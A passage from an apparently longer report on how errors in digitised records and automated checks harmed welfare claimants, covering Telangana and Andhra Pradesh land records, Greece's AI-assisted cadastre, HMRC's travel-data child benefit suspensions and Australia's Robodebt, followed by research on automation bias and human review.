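Gaddamidi Rajeshwari bought 1.28 acres in Telangana in 2018 for 30,000 rupees and has the title deed. To claim farm payments she also needs a passbook, the state's document of landownership. In October 2020 Telangana launched an online land records system called Dharani. When she and her husband looked up their plot, the survey number identifying it was missing, and nobody could add it by hand. People's Archive of Rural India reports that they applied to the district office in November 2022 and then visited government offices every week. By January 2023 they still had no passbook. They estimated they had lost about 40,000 rupees in farm payments.

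Mudavath Badya, who is 80, owns two acres in the same district. Dharani lists him as "Badya Lambada", which is his first name and the name of his community. He asked for a correction in 2021, but nothing happened. Without the correction, he cannot get the state's farm payment, which would be worth 20,000 rupees a year to him.

A district official who did not want to be named said that the state was trying to correct Dharani's problems and that the problems had become a political tool. By then people could apply to change ten kinds of detail, including names, and Telangana did correct thousands of records. But Bhargavi Vuppala, a counsellor with the farmers' support group KisanMitra, said the options were still quite limited. She said the form allowed only a change of successor for land that the government had assigned to a poor family.

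A clerk can note an unforeseen problem in the margin of a paper register, but an online form accepts only the corrections its designers thought of. A missing plot is especially awkward because there is no entry to correct. In April 2025 Telangana's new government replaced Dharani with another portal, Bhu Bharati. These cases predate Bhu Bharati, so they don't show how well it handles corrections. Moving the old records to a new website would not by itself restore a missing survey number.

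### Farm payments that inherit the error

India's central and state governments use land records to decide which farmers to pay. The central scheme, PM-Kisan, gives landowning farm families 6,000 rupees a year. Telangana's Rythu Bandhu paid owners 5,000 rupees an acre twice a year. Andhra Pradesh's scheme, Rythu Bharosa, was also meant to reach farmers with no land of their own.

In Kasimkota, a village in Andhra Pradesh, 12 farmers from the Madiga community, a Dalit caste, stopped receiving payments from both PM-Kisan and Rythu Bharosa. The state had given each of them half an acre in 1996. They found that their names had disappeared from the digital ownership record. Local officials agreed that the farmers had all the right papers but could not restore the payments. Aaisha told the Pulitzer Center, "We have a technical glitch". She said a correction has to go from the local land office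 to the district's top official and then to a technician, which can take three months.

The National Informatics Centre, the government agency that runs the land software, replied that its land records team only supplies land details to the agriculture department and the state's payment system, and has no part in the payment schemes. This is probably accurate. But it means that the people who deal with payments are separate from those who can edit the database, as in Kamala's case.

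Rangayya, a 67-year-old farmer in Telangana, received three Rythu Bandhu instalments of 25,000 rupees each for his five acres. He says the payments stopped when his record was added to the Dharani land register, although his name is correct there and the central government still pays him under PM-Kisan. No official could tell him why. The timing suggests that Dharani was responsible but does not prove it.

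LibTech India has the broadest figures, from PM-Kisan data on more than 5.6 million registered farmers in Andhra Pradesh for payments up to July 2021. More than 417,000 of them, about 7%, had never received a payment, though some may not have been eligible. Bank rejections and action by the state accounted for nearly two thirds of the missing money, and problems with Aadhaar for 8.4%. These categories do not isolate land records, so the figures do not show how many farmers lost money because of a land entry.

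Telangana updated its land records across almost the whole state before it launched its farm payment scheme, Rythu Bandhu, in 2018. In *Linking welfare distribution to land records*, Uday, Zaveri and Thomas (2020) found no major ownership disputes over nearly 95% of the area covered. But the update did not record tenancies, so tenant farmers got nothing. In the two villages the researchers studied, the scheme had also overpaid 4.6 million rupees on 397 acres. That is about 11,600 rupees an acre, or between two and three instalments. Most people in their discussion groups did not know of any way to complain, though they were happier with Rythu Bandhu than with PM-Kisan.

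PM-Kisan pays families, but most states record land by individual owner, so states have to combine several databases to work out who belongs to which family. Each added database brings its own errors.

Telangana's tenants lost out because the state chose to pay owners, and its software applied that rule correctly. Andhra Pradesh did intend to pay landless tenants, but a 2022 survey of nearly 4,000 tenants by the farmers' organisation Rythu Swarajya Vedika found that only 3% of the landless ones were receiving Rythu Bharosa. More than 90% had suffered severe crop losses in at least one of the previous three years, and 1% had received disaster compensation. The overwritten column may be part of the reason, but many tenants would be hard to identify anyway because their leases are unwritten. The state now issues tenants cultivator cards, which expire after 11 months.

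### Greece's contract-checking AI

Greece is building a national land register, the Hellenic Cadastre, to replace 392 local mortgage offices. Before a sale or inheritance enters the register, a supervisor must check that the contract meets the legal conditions and that the right documents are attached. Deputy digital minister Konstantinos Kyranakis said in Proto Thema (2024) that some contracts run to 200 pages or more. In September 2024, after a pilot, the Cadastre began using AI to help. The tool runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, according to the OECD's *Law 5142/2024* (2025).

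AMNA's *Land registry* describes software that reads the contract, identifies the type of transaction and finds the details the law requires for that type. It then checks whether anything is missing, such as a property tax statement, and drafts a recommendation to approve or reject. The supervisor makes the decision. Ministers expected the cost of a check to fall from 15 euros to as little as 30 cents.

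The legal basis came about a month after the launch. Article 11 of *Νόμος υπ’ αριθμ. 5142* (Greek Government Gazette, 2024) allows the Cadastre to use AI to draft recommendations. Officials are not bound by these recommendations and need not give reasons for departing from them. In Telangana, by contrast, officials had to justify overruling the Samagra Vedika software. The Greek rule supports independent judgment by making disagreement easier. It also means that the Cadastre may have no record of why its supervisors disagreed with the tool, and such a record would be an easy way to find the tool's mistakes.

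Proto Thema's *Land Registry* (2025) reports that supervisors had issued 118,000 decisions with the tool's support by June 2025, and RE+D Magazine's *Hellenic Cadastre nears completion after decades of implementation* (2026) puts the total at 310,000 by April 2026. The Cadastre's president, Stelios Sakaretsios, said that a full legal check used to take up to two hours and now takes less than ten minutes. He described the accuracy as "comparable – and in many cases superior" but gave no figures. A supervisor cannot read a 200-page contract in ten minutes and so must rely on the tool to find what matters.

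It is hard to tell how much of the Cadastre's recent progress is due to AI, because over the same period the Cadastre also set up special teams to clear the backlog and moved most transactions online. RE+D Magazine reports that it completed 251,000 cases in 2024 and 650,000 in 2025, an increase of about 160%. *Αλλάζουμε το κράτος στην πράξη* (2026), a set of slides from the Greek Ministry of Digital Governance, puts the 2024 figure at 434,000, which makes the increase about 50%. Backlogs have fallen by 80% in Athens and 90% in Thessaloniki.

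### Errors already in the Greek register

A contract check cannot detect mistakes that surveyors made when they first recorded the land, and the Greek register has many. PASOK-KINAL's *Πρόωρη περαίωση, μεταφορά εκκρεμοτήτων, στρεβλώσεις ανταγωνισμού* (2026), a parliamentary question from 28 opposition members, cites a national audit court report. About 3.45 million property rights, 8.8% of the total, are listed under "unknown owner". About 233,000 objections and requests for correction were pending. Proto Thema reported that 29,525 parcels need new boundaries because of serious failures in the early surveys.

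The government has allowed the register to open in some areas before officials have dealt with the objections there. A note on the property's page marks each unresolved case. The Greek Ministry of Digital Governance defends this as a way to finish a decades-old project. In May 2026 it told a member of parliament that the figure of 233,000 was an estimate of all the cases that would eventually go to review committees. It said that only about 15,000 were ready to be sent and that it aimed to finish by the end of 2028.

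Owners have eight years to challenge a wrong first entry in court, after which the law treats the entry as conclusive. An owner who lives abroad and never checks could therefore lose the chance to challenge it. Under the 2024 law that authorised the AI tool, neighbours who do not object to a boundary correction within 30 days of being notified count as agreeing to it.

### No published error rate

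The opposition members asked the ministry how it prevents supervisors from relying too much on the AI, how it documents human judgment and how it checks the tool's accuracy over time. The Greek Ministry of Digital Governance's reply, *Απάντηση στην υπ’ αρ. 5777-561/2.6.2026 Ερώτηση και Αίτηση Κατάθεσης Εγγράφων* (2026), describes the tool as a "digital assistant" that helps staff find documents and compare them with legal requirements, and says it never replaces the person who decides. The reply gives no error rate and mentions no accuracy checks. In May the ministry had described more ambitious AI that automatically finds the applicable legal rule and possible legal defects. A hurried supervisor is less likely to notice a mistake about which rule applies than a missing attachment.

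If the tool wrongly flags a document as missing and the supervisor agrees, the buyer will complain. If it misses a real defect, nobody has a reason to look again until a dispute arises, perhaps years later, because both parties got what they wanted. Complaints will therefore understate how often the tool makes the errors that do lasting damage to the register.

Lawyers who had not seen the tool's recommendations could measure these errors by rechecking a random sample of 3,000 approved contracts. If 1% were wrong, they would find about 30. At two hours per contract, the work would take 6,000 hours. By the president's figures, the tool has saved up to 570,000 hours on 310,000 contracts, so the check would use about 1% of the time saved.

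Greece may go further with automation. In June 2025 the Cadastre was close to an agreement with notaries on a digital summary of each contract, with fixed fields for the parties, the price and the property. If every field agreed with the official registers, an algorithm would approve the transaction and issue the certificate within minutes. This fixed rule would be easier to check than a language model's reading of 200 pages, but it would also approve a sale by someone the register wrongly listed as the owner.

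### What document-reading AI could do in India

The Indian government has said it wants to use AI on land data, for example to detect trees, trace building outlines and map land cover. None of these uses would identify the tenant who farms a field. AI that reads old documents would be more useful for the errors in these cases.

In 2023 Basingh Munda, a farmer in Jharkhand, received an online tax receipt that listed his family's land as 52 acres and 5 dismil (a dismil is a hundredth of an acre). Records from 2017 listed 52 acres and 52 dismil, so a lost final digit would explain the difference. Pulitzer Center's *In the Land of Birsa Munda’s Rebellion, a New Dispossession* (2026) reports that he asked for a correction in 2023 and 2024 and that the entry was still wrong in January 2025. Villagers suspect deliberate manipulation. Sukesh Ranjan, a local revenue inspector, acknowledged that records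 were missing and that corrections were still going on after eight years. He could not say when they would end.

Software that reads the old page and compares it with the database could find this kind of discrepancy across a whole district and flag cases for staff to check. The software could also read parts of the record that digitisation left out. A survey by a campaign group, Save the Khatiyan, found that most of Jharkhand's online records omit the village notes, which cover matters such as pending land disputes.

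The danger is greater if the AI's reading becomes the official entry. Language models can produce a plausible name or number where the page is illegible. Rajeshwari could see that her survey number was missing, but an invented number would look like any other. Checking it would require the original record, which may not exist. Rashmi Katyayan, a lawyer who has advised Jharkhand's land department, said that thieves took maps from a high-security office in Ranchi in 2023, leaving nothing to compare the online maps with.

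A tool like the Greek one might also have flagged the missing signatures on the Gadabapalam papers, since it is best at checking for missing items. But an official had already approved the transfer without them, and under the Greek rule that official could have ignored the warning without giving a reason.

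## Official inquiries in Britain and Australia

The farmers of Chatterjeepuram could not find out why their names had disappeared from the land register, because only one local official can see who edited it. Some official inquiries have the legal power to demand such evidence, and in Britain and Australia they have used it to examine schemes that wrongly stopped benefits or demanded money back. In both cases, the records were good enough for their original purpose but inadequate for the new one. Britain's tax authority used airline passenger data to find out who had emigrated, and Australia's welfare department used yearly tax totals to work out what people had earned in a particular fortnight. Both schemes matched records and applied simple rules rather than using modern AI.

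### Flight bookings as evidence of emigration

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. A family normally has to live in the UK to qualify, but after the first claim HMRC may not hear from them again until the child turns 16. A family that moves abroad can therefore keep receiving payments for years. In 2021 HMRC began talking to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, about using its travel data to find these families. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) covers the project from then until spring 2026.

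Airlines must send the Home Office their passengers' details before each flight. The data list people who meant to travel, including those who missed the flight or changed their minds. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the data on arrivals were not on the systems the Home Office uses for sharing. A family that cancelled a holiday at the last minute, or flew out and came home by ferry, could look as if it had left for good. The Home Office warned HMRC that the airline data could only be a starting point for enquiries.

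The pilot ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office details of a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and 4,262 of them seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff looked these people up in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages to HMRC. This check removed 527 people, or 12% of the matches, who appeared to still be working in the UK, and other checks removed 79. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended their payments the same day and asked for proof that they lived in the UK. It ended the payments of anyone who didn't reply.

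HMRC found that 2,245 of the 3,656 claimants (61%) were ineligible. They made up 54% of all the matches it investigated, including those the employment check removed. Only about one in 89 claimants in the sample was among these 2,245, so the travel data were a strong clue. But 1,411 eligible families lost their payments while HMRC checked. HMRC concluded from the 61% figure that it was right to suspend payments at once.

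### What changed after the pilot

HMRC made three changes before it expanded the scheme in August 2025. One was unplanned: it had intended to use experienced compliance staff from tax credits, an older benefit, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The employment check takes judgment, because a gap in someone's pay or a foreign employer can make the record hard to read, and HMRC thought it too complicated for beginners. At a workshop in May 2025, staff agreed to move the check to the end of the enquiry, when a family would already have lost its money.

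The workshop also agreed on a longer form for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). HMRC needed more information to apply the rules agreed when Britain left the EU, but it sent the form to all these travellers whatever their nationality. The form had 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot, and HMRC had not tested it.

The pilot covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout accidentally covered the previous five years. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made it more likely that HMRC would question a parent about an absence that had ended before the child was born.

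By the end of October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries, 5,240 of them in the week of 20 October, and had suspended payments in every case. A family with two children would lose about £45 a week at 2026 rates. *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, by The Detail, a Northern Irish news site that investigated the scheme with The Guardian, describes a woman whose benefit was stopped although she never boarded her plane, because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. Another woman had missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

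HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment. But these staff were applying a fixed rule by hand, and their involvement is a weak safeguard when they are new, have thousands of cases to open and no longer make the main check that could clear someone.

Northern Ireland had the worst results. Many people there fly out of Belfast but return through Dublin, then drive home across a land border where crossings aren't recorded. HMRC officials knew about this kind of gap in the data. One told MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, too few for the problem to stand out. A letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026) gives the final count for the rollout. Of 826 families investigated in Northern Ireland, 744 were eligible, so nine out of ten suspensions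 were wrong.

HMRC's internal auditors found in December 2025 that the scheme had no senior responsible owner, the official who answers for a government project, and that junior staff had taken the main decisions without enough scrutiny. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with a match, so HMRC did not tell the board that it was dropping the early employment check. The board has since told the auditors that it would expect to hear about a major change of this kind.

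HMRC's performance figures measured fraud found and money saved. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise, but phone calls did. Those calls, along with press reports and letters from MPs, alerted managers in mid-October. HMRC then stopped opening cases, apologised and let people confirm by phone that they were eligible. It also ran a simpler version of the employment check on everyone, and wage records it already held cleared families whose payments had stopped. This restored 5,327 payments by mid-November.

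The missing employment check was not the main cause of the harm, however. By April 2026 HMRC had cleared 14,156 families, and the check accounts for only 5,327 of them (38%). The other 8,829 had to prove their eligibility themselves, so most of the cleared families would probably have lost payments even if HMRC had kept the check. The National Audit Office press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* says that HMRC suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants without warning. That figure seems to leave out the 5,327, whose payments HMRC had also suspended.

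### Why the published error rates differ

In the months after the rollout, newspapers and officials gave very different figures for the share of suspended claimants who were ineligible, though they were describing the same families. The Detail put it at 4.3% at the end of December. Marks told MPs in January that it was just under 5%, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). HMRC said 40% in March, the National Audit Office said 38% in June, and HMRC said 39% in September.

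Most of the difference is a matter of timing. Eligible parents had every reason to phone at once, while people who had emigrated mostly had no reason to reply, and HMRC closed their cases only after the deadlines had passed. The figures in Marks's September letter show the effect:

| End of month | Found eligible | Found ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
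| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

Some of the early figures were also wrong. In January Marks told MPs that HMRC had found 17,048 families eligible by the end of December, or 71%. The corrected number is 12,800. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of Marks's letter to MPs in March, explains that HMRC had wrongly included cases it had assessed but never opened. HMRC had also reported 346 cases in Northern Ireland when there were about 800.

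The remaining gap between 38% and 40% comes from appeals. The auditors counted 9,010 claims as ineligible in April and another 507 as still open because the families had asked HMRC to reconsider. HMRC's April figure of 9,500 appears to include those 507 claims (9,010 + 507 = 9,517).

None of these percentages measures exactly how many families had left the country. In January, Marks said that the people in the open cases had answered no calls or letters and that HMRC deemed them to have gone abroad. Nearly all the findings of ineligibility came in the following two months, so many were probably based on a lack of reply, as in Denton County's removal of voters who missed a deadline. Most of the families who didn't reply may well have emigrated, but some could have moved house or been unable to face the form. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*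 reports that HMRC reversed about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility on appeal. Conversely, some people who confirmed their eligibility by phone without documents may not have been eligible.

### The savings and the relaunch

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected in the first year. The £60 million works out at about £6,300 for each claim it stopped. A family with one child gets about £1,400 a year, so the estimate must include several years of payments per family. Based on the pilot, HMRC had forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the government usually expects.

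By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. Roughly one in 280 of the families whose payments it had wrongly suspended received compensation. HMRC cites the low total as a sign that the harm was limited, but it compensated only claimants who could show financial loss or distress, and most people who have just got their money back will not start another dispute with the tax office. HMRC restored the missed payments in full, but it could not tell the auditors how long families had waited for them.

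The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC should keep trying new ways of using data against fraud and error despite this experience. The pilot supports that view, because it found a problem in more than half the cases it selected, which few benefit checks do. Britain's Targeted Case Reviews found problems in 20% of theirs. The criticism of the first rollout is that HMRC stopped payments on evidence that justified only an inquiry.

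The relaunch in March 2026 changed that rule. HMRC now writes first and gives the family a month to reply. It suspends payment only if the family doesn't answer, and allows another month before ending the claim. Staff check wage records before writing, and the matching now covers ferries and the Channel Tunnel. The checks now leave out Northern Irish residents who travelled to Ireland and children born after the absence. The first form has no more than 18 questions. HMRC began with 50 new cases a week and had a separate team check every one. The wage check still can't clear self-employed people or those living on benefits, who make up most of the cases, according to The Detail.

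By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in almost half of those it closed. The final share of ineligible claimants could be higher, because eligible people replied sooner in the first rollout. Marks's letter also says that total savings will fall short of the forecast. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to look further back for absences, as it did by accident in 2025. This time it promises to exclude absences that ended before the claim began.

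The Department for Work and Pensions is considering whether to use the same travel data for the benefits it pays. If it does, an unused plane ticket could put several payments in doubt at once.

### A year's income divided by 26

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that began in 2015 and tried to recover welfare overpayments going back to the financial year 2010-11. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed the welfare department only what employers had reported for the year or for a longer spell of work. The department therefore spread the total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the average was higher, it treated the difference as undeclared income and calculated a debt. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford,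 a social policy professor who warned about the method in 2017, recalls thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

In an invented example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, a person can earn A$100 without losing any of it, and every further dollar earned reduces it by 50 cents. Ella works for the first 13 fortnights of the year and doesn't claim. She then loses her job, claims for the other 13 and correctly reports no earnings for that period.

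| Per fortnight | While Ella is working | While Ella is claiming |
|---|---|---|
| What she really earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | none | A$50 |

Her yearly income is A$26,000, which the tax office has recorded correctly. Averaged over 26 fortnights, it comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have fallen by A$450 (half of A$900), so the department would conclude that it had overpaid her by that amount in each of 13 fortnights. It would bill her A$5,850, even though she owes nothing.

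Averaging can produce a false debt even with correct records of which fortnights Ella claimed for. Suppose she claims all year but works in only five fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each. Her benefit correctly falls to zero in those five, a total reduction of A$2,500. Averaging spreads the A$10,000 over the year, at about A$385 a fortnight, and gives a total reduction of A$3,700. She would owe a false debt of A$1,200 despite having declared all her income on time.

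Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady wages. Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide. It also works badly for people with irregular hours. Both groups often need benefits for part of a year, so the method was least accurate for many of the people it was checking. The errors could not cancel out, because the scheme existed to collect debts.

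### The Royal Commission's findings

In August 2022 the Australian government set up a Royal Commission into Robodebt under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. Royal Commissions are Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry and can compel witnesses and documents. The commission's report, published in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

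According to a summary of the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, averaging gave inaccurate results and did not follow the law on how to calculate income. *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, published in the Australian legal magazine LSJ, notes that the department had used automated averaging before. Robodebt was unlawful because it used a yearly average as the only proof of what somebody earned in a given fortnight. To claim money back, the department had to be satisfied that the person had received too much in that fortnight, and a yearly total can't show that.

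The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Normally the department would have had to show that a debt existed, but under Robodebt it sent people the discrepancy and left them to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were several years old. Someone who had worked at a café that had since closed might have no way to do this. The department would have treated Ella's failure to find her payslips as confirmation of the debt.

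The commission found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the legislation. Once the scheme was running, people who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that numerous decisions at the tribunal's first level ruled against the use of averaging, while the scheme continued until 2019. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, and they bound the department only in the individual case. A successful appeal therefore cancelled one debt but left the method in place, much as a clerk who overrode Kamala's flag would leave the 12 acres in the land register.

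Barnold Law notes that the commission's report also contains damning comments on two oversight bodies: the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against the government, and the office of the Information Commissioner, which is responsible for privacy.

Ministers had justified the scheme partly as a way to catch welfare cheats. A briefing on the report released by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, repeats the commission's statement that the evidence showed fraud in the welfare system was minuscule. Mistaken overpayments are a separate and larger category, but because fraud was so rare, an accusation was more likely to fall on an honest person, as in the base-rate example.

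The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and the scheme ended in 2020. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that from 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund what it had collected, drop the rest and pay a further A$112 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, without explaining whom it counts.

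Lawyers for the victims later went back to court with evidence from the Royal Commission's hearings, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In February 2025, the National Anti-Corruption Commission began investigating six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, after at first declining to do so. Reform of the law on automated decisions has been slower.

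### What legal powers uncover and what they miss

The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the commission's preface. Reporters can publish leaks and make freedom of information requests, but they could not have done this, because a government can refuse a request or black out the important lines in a document, and officials need not answer reporters' questions under oath.

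The British case allows a more direct comparison, because journalists, members of Parliament and auditors all asked about the same scheme. When MPs asked Marks in January why HMRC had moved the employment check, he said it was to "streamline the process". The auditors, who had access to files and staff, learned that HMRC had not had enough experienced people. Also in January, a minister told an MP that HMRC could not completely separate the families cleared by wage records from those who had sent in evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026). By June the auditors had a figure of 5,327 for the families cleared by wage records.

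Journalists found the problem before the official inquiries did. HMRC was changing the scheme within weeks of the first press reports, while the auditors did not publish until the following June. The Detail used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal report from mid-November, in which officials still expected to find about 64% of the cases ineligible. In Australia, the commission reported eight years after Robodebt began and three years after it ended, by which time a court case had already won the refunds.

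Inquiries also depend on what the department chose to measure. The National Audit Office did not examine individual claims or assess the quality of the Home Office's data, and it used HMRC's case figures without auditing them. Its account of families' distress comes from media reports. HMRC could not tell it how many people had received the 73-question form.

Deaths are the worst harm linked to the scheme and the hardest to count. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. World Socialist Web Site (2026), a strongly partisan outlet, reports that the Australian Senate received figures in 2018 showing that about 2,030 people had died after getting a notice between July 2016 and October 2018. It adds that there are no reliable statistics on suicides. The 2,030 figure includes deaths from every cause, and many people in a group of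 several hundred thousand would have died in that period anyway. Estimating how many deaths the scheme caused would require a comparison with similar people who got no notice.

Corrections to official figures can also be slow to reach other official documents. In March 2026 HMRC withdrew its claim that more than 70% of the suspended families were eligible. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), a call for evidence open until July, still stated that HMRC had restored payments in over 70% of cases.

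## Evidence on human review, notice and appeal

HMRC, DWP and the Greek land register all say that a person makes every decision. This protects people only if the official can tell when the software is wrong, or if those affected can get officials to correct a mistake afterwards. Researchers have tested officials' judgment in experiments, and most of the evidence on appeals comes from lawsuits.

### What people do with wrong advice

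Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. One of the most relevant tests on people who do benefits work comes from Los Angeles. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave caseworkers from nonprofit organisations difficult but realistic multiple-choice questions about benefit rules. Caseworkers without help got 49% right. The others saw suggestions from a chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100%.

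Suggestions that were at least 96% accurate raised the caseworkers' score by 27 percentage points, to about 76%, so the caseworkers must have failed to follow a correct suggestion on about a fifth of the questions. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on the easy questions, where they cut accuracy by two thirds. On a question that 90% of caseworkers would have answered correctly unaided, only about 30% did so after seeing a wrong suggestion.

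These caseworkers could compare the advice with what they knew of the rules. A pension clerk who reads that a widow owns 12 acres has nothing to check this against, so officials may well find errors in records harder to catch than errors in advice about the rules.

Other experiments found much less reliance on wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. But the experiment measured only whether people acted on bad advice, not whether they overlooked a problem because the software had not flagged it.

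In two earlier experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, but they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. If officials behave the same way, their reviews will correct fewer mistakes for some of the groups whose records are already the least reliable.

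The results differ partly because the tasks were different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the screen design and who is accountable for the result. Officials in Telangana, for example, had a reason to side with the software because they had to justify overruling it.

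People may trust simple rules more than they trust AI. According to the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, caseworkers have the final say over the results of Avola, a tool that applies legal rules to a case. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance". It describes a hypothetical scenario in which the automatic check against the population register fails and the caseworker doesn't notice, because everyone in the office believes that the tool merely implements the law.

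### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, argues (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. These rules assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but he reads the evidence as showing that they mostly can't. The rules then make a faulty system look acceptable, and both the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who was supposed to check it. Workload adds to the problem, since overseers are on a tight schedule and "have many cases to review", he says in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

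Green wants an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt it. In *Humans in the Loop*, a report on American public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) also treat whether to use an algorithm as the first question.

A trial of 4,681 cases in American child protection gives the best evidence against Green's pessimism. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave workers an algorithm's assessment as they decided which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency investigated Black children less. Workers shifted investigations towards the children at greatest risk but did not simply follow the algorithm. The researchers' simulations suggest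 that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

The trial shows that human oversight can work, but it is also the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they adopt a system.

People also make mistakes without any algorithm. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 44% of refusals of food aid in the United States are incorrect. Removing people altogether can be worse. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that Michigan's MiDAS system accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud over two years with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong.

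In a trial by Magesh and colleagues, eight officials in Colorado worked through 200 old unemployment claims, alternating between weeks with an AI tool and weeks without it. The tool suggested what to ask the worker or employer and drafted the questions. All eight called it useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per claim. Senior staff who compared the questions without knowing who had written them saw no clear difference in quality.

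The same staff preferred what the officials wrote unaided during the trial to what the department had originally sent, by 56% to 26%. The officials in the trial had no backlog, but they may also have been better than average or taken more care because researchers were watching, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having more time. Still, an agency that had compared the AI-assisted questions only with its past work would have credited the software with an improvement that officials made without it.

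### Indiana loses its caseworkers

Besides reviewing finished decisions, officials help complete files, for example by calling a client about a missing payslip or noticing that someone has misread a question. In December 2006 Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract that took most of this work away from local offices. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) measured the consequences.

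Before the change, each caseworker had a list of families, met them in person and guided them through the forms. Afterwards clients applied online or by phone, a computer put each task in a queue, and callers spoke to a different operator every time. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. The automation consisted of web forms, scanned documents and task queues, not AI. State officials formally kept the final decision on eligibility throughout.

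In Indiana, operators often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and denial notices never explained the mistake. Clients had to resubmit documents that the state already held on paper, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing. One woman missed a renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She rang the call centre to explain but still lost her health cover and then her food aid. Her story comes from the state's later lawsuit against IBM, in which the state had an interest in making the company look bad.

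The state halted the rollout in January 2009, when it had reached 59 of the 92 counties. Wu and Meyer compared enrolment there with enrolment in the other counties, leaving out the two most populous because they were too different. Enrolment had followed similar trends in both groups before the change, so it is reasonable to attribute the later gap to the new system.

| Programme | How often people renew | Enrolment after one year | Extra people leaving each month, per 100 enrolled |
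|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid | Every 6 months | −24% | 1.05 |
| Food aid | Every 6 to 12 months | −15% | 0.74 |
| Medicaid (health cover) | Every 12 months | −4% | 0.04 (could be zero) |

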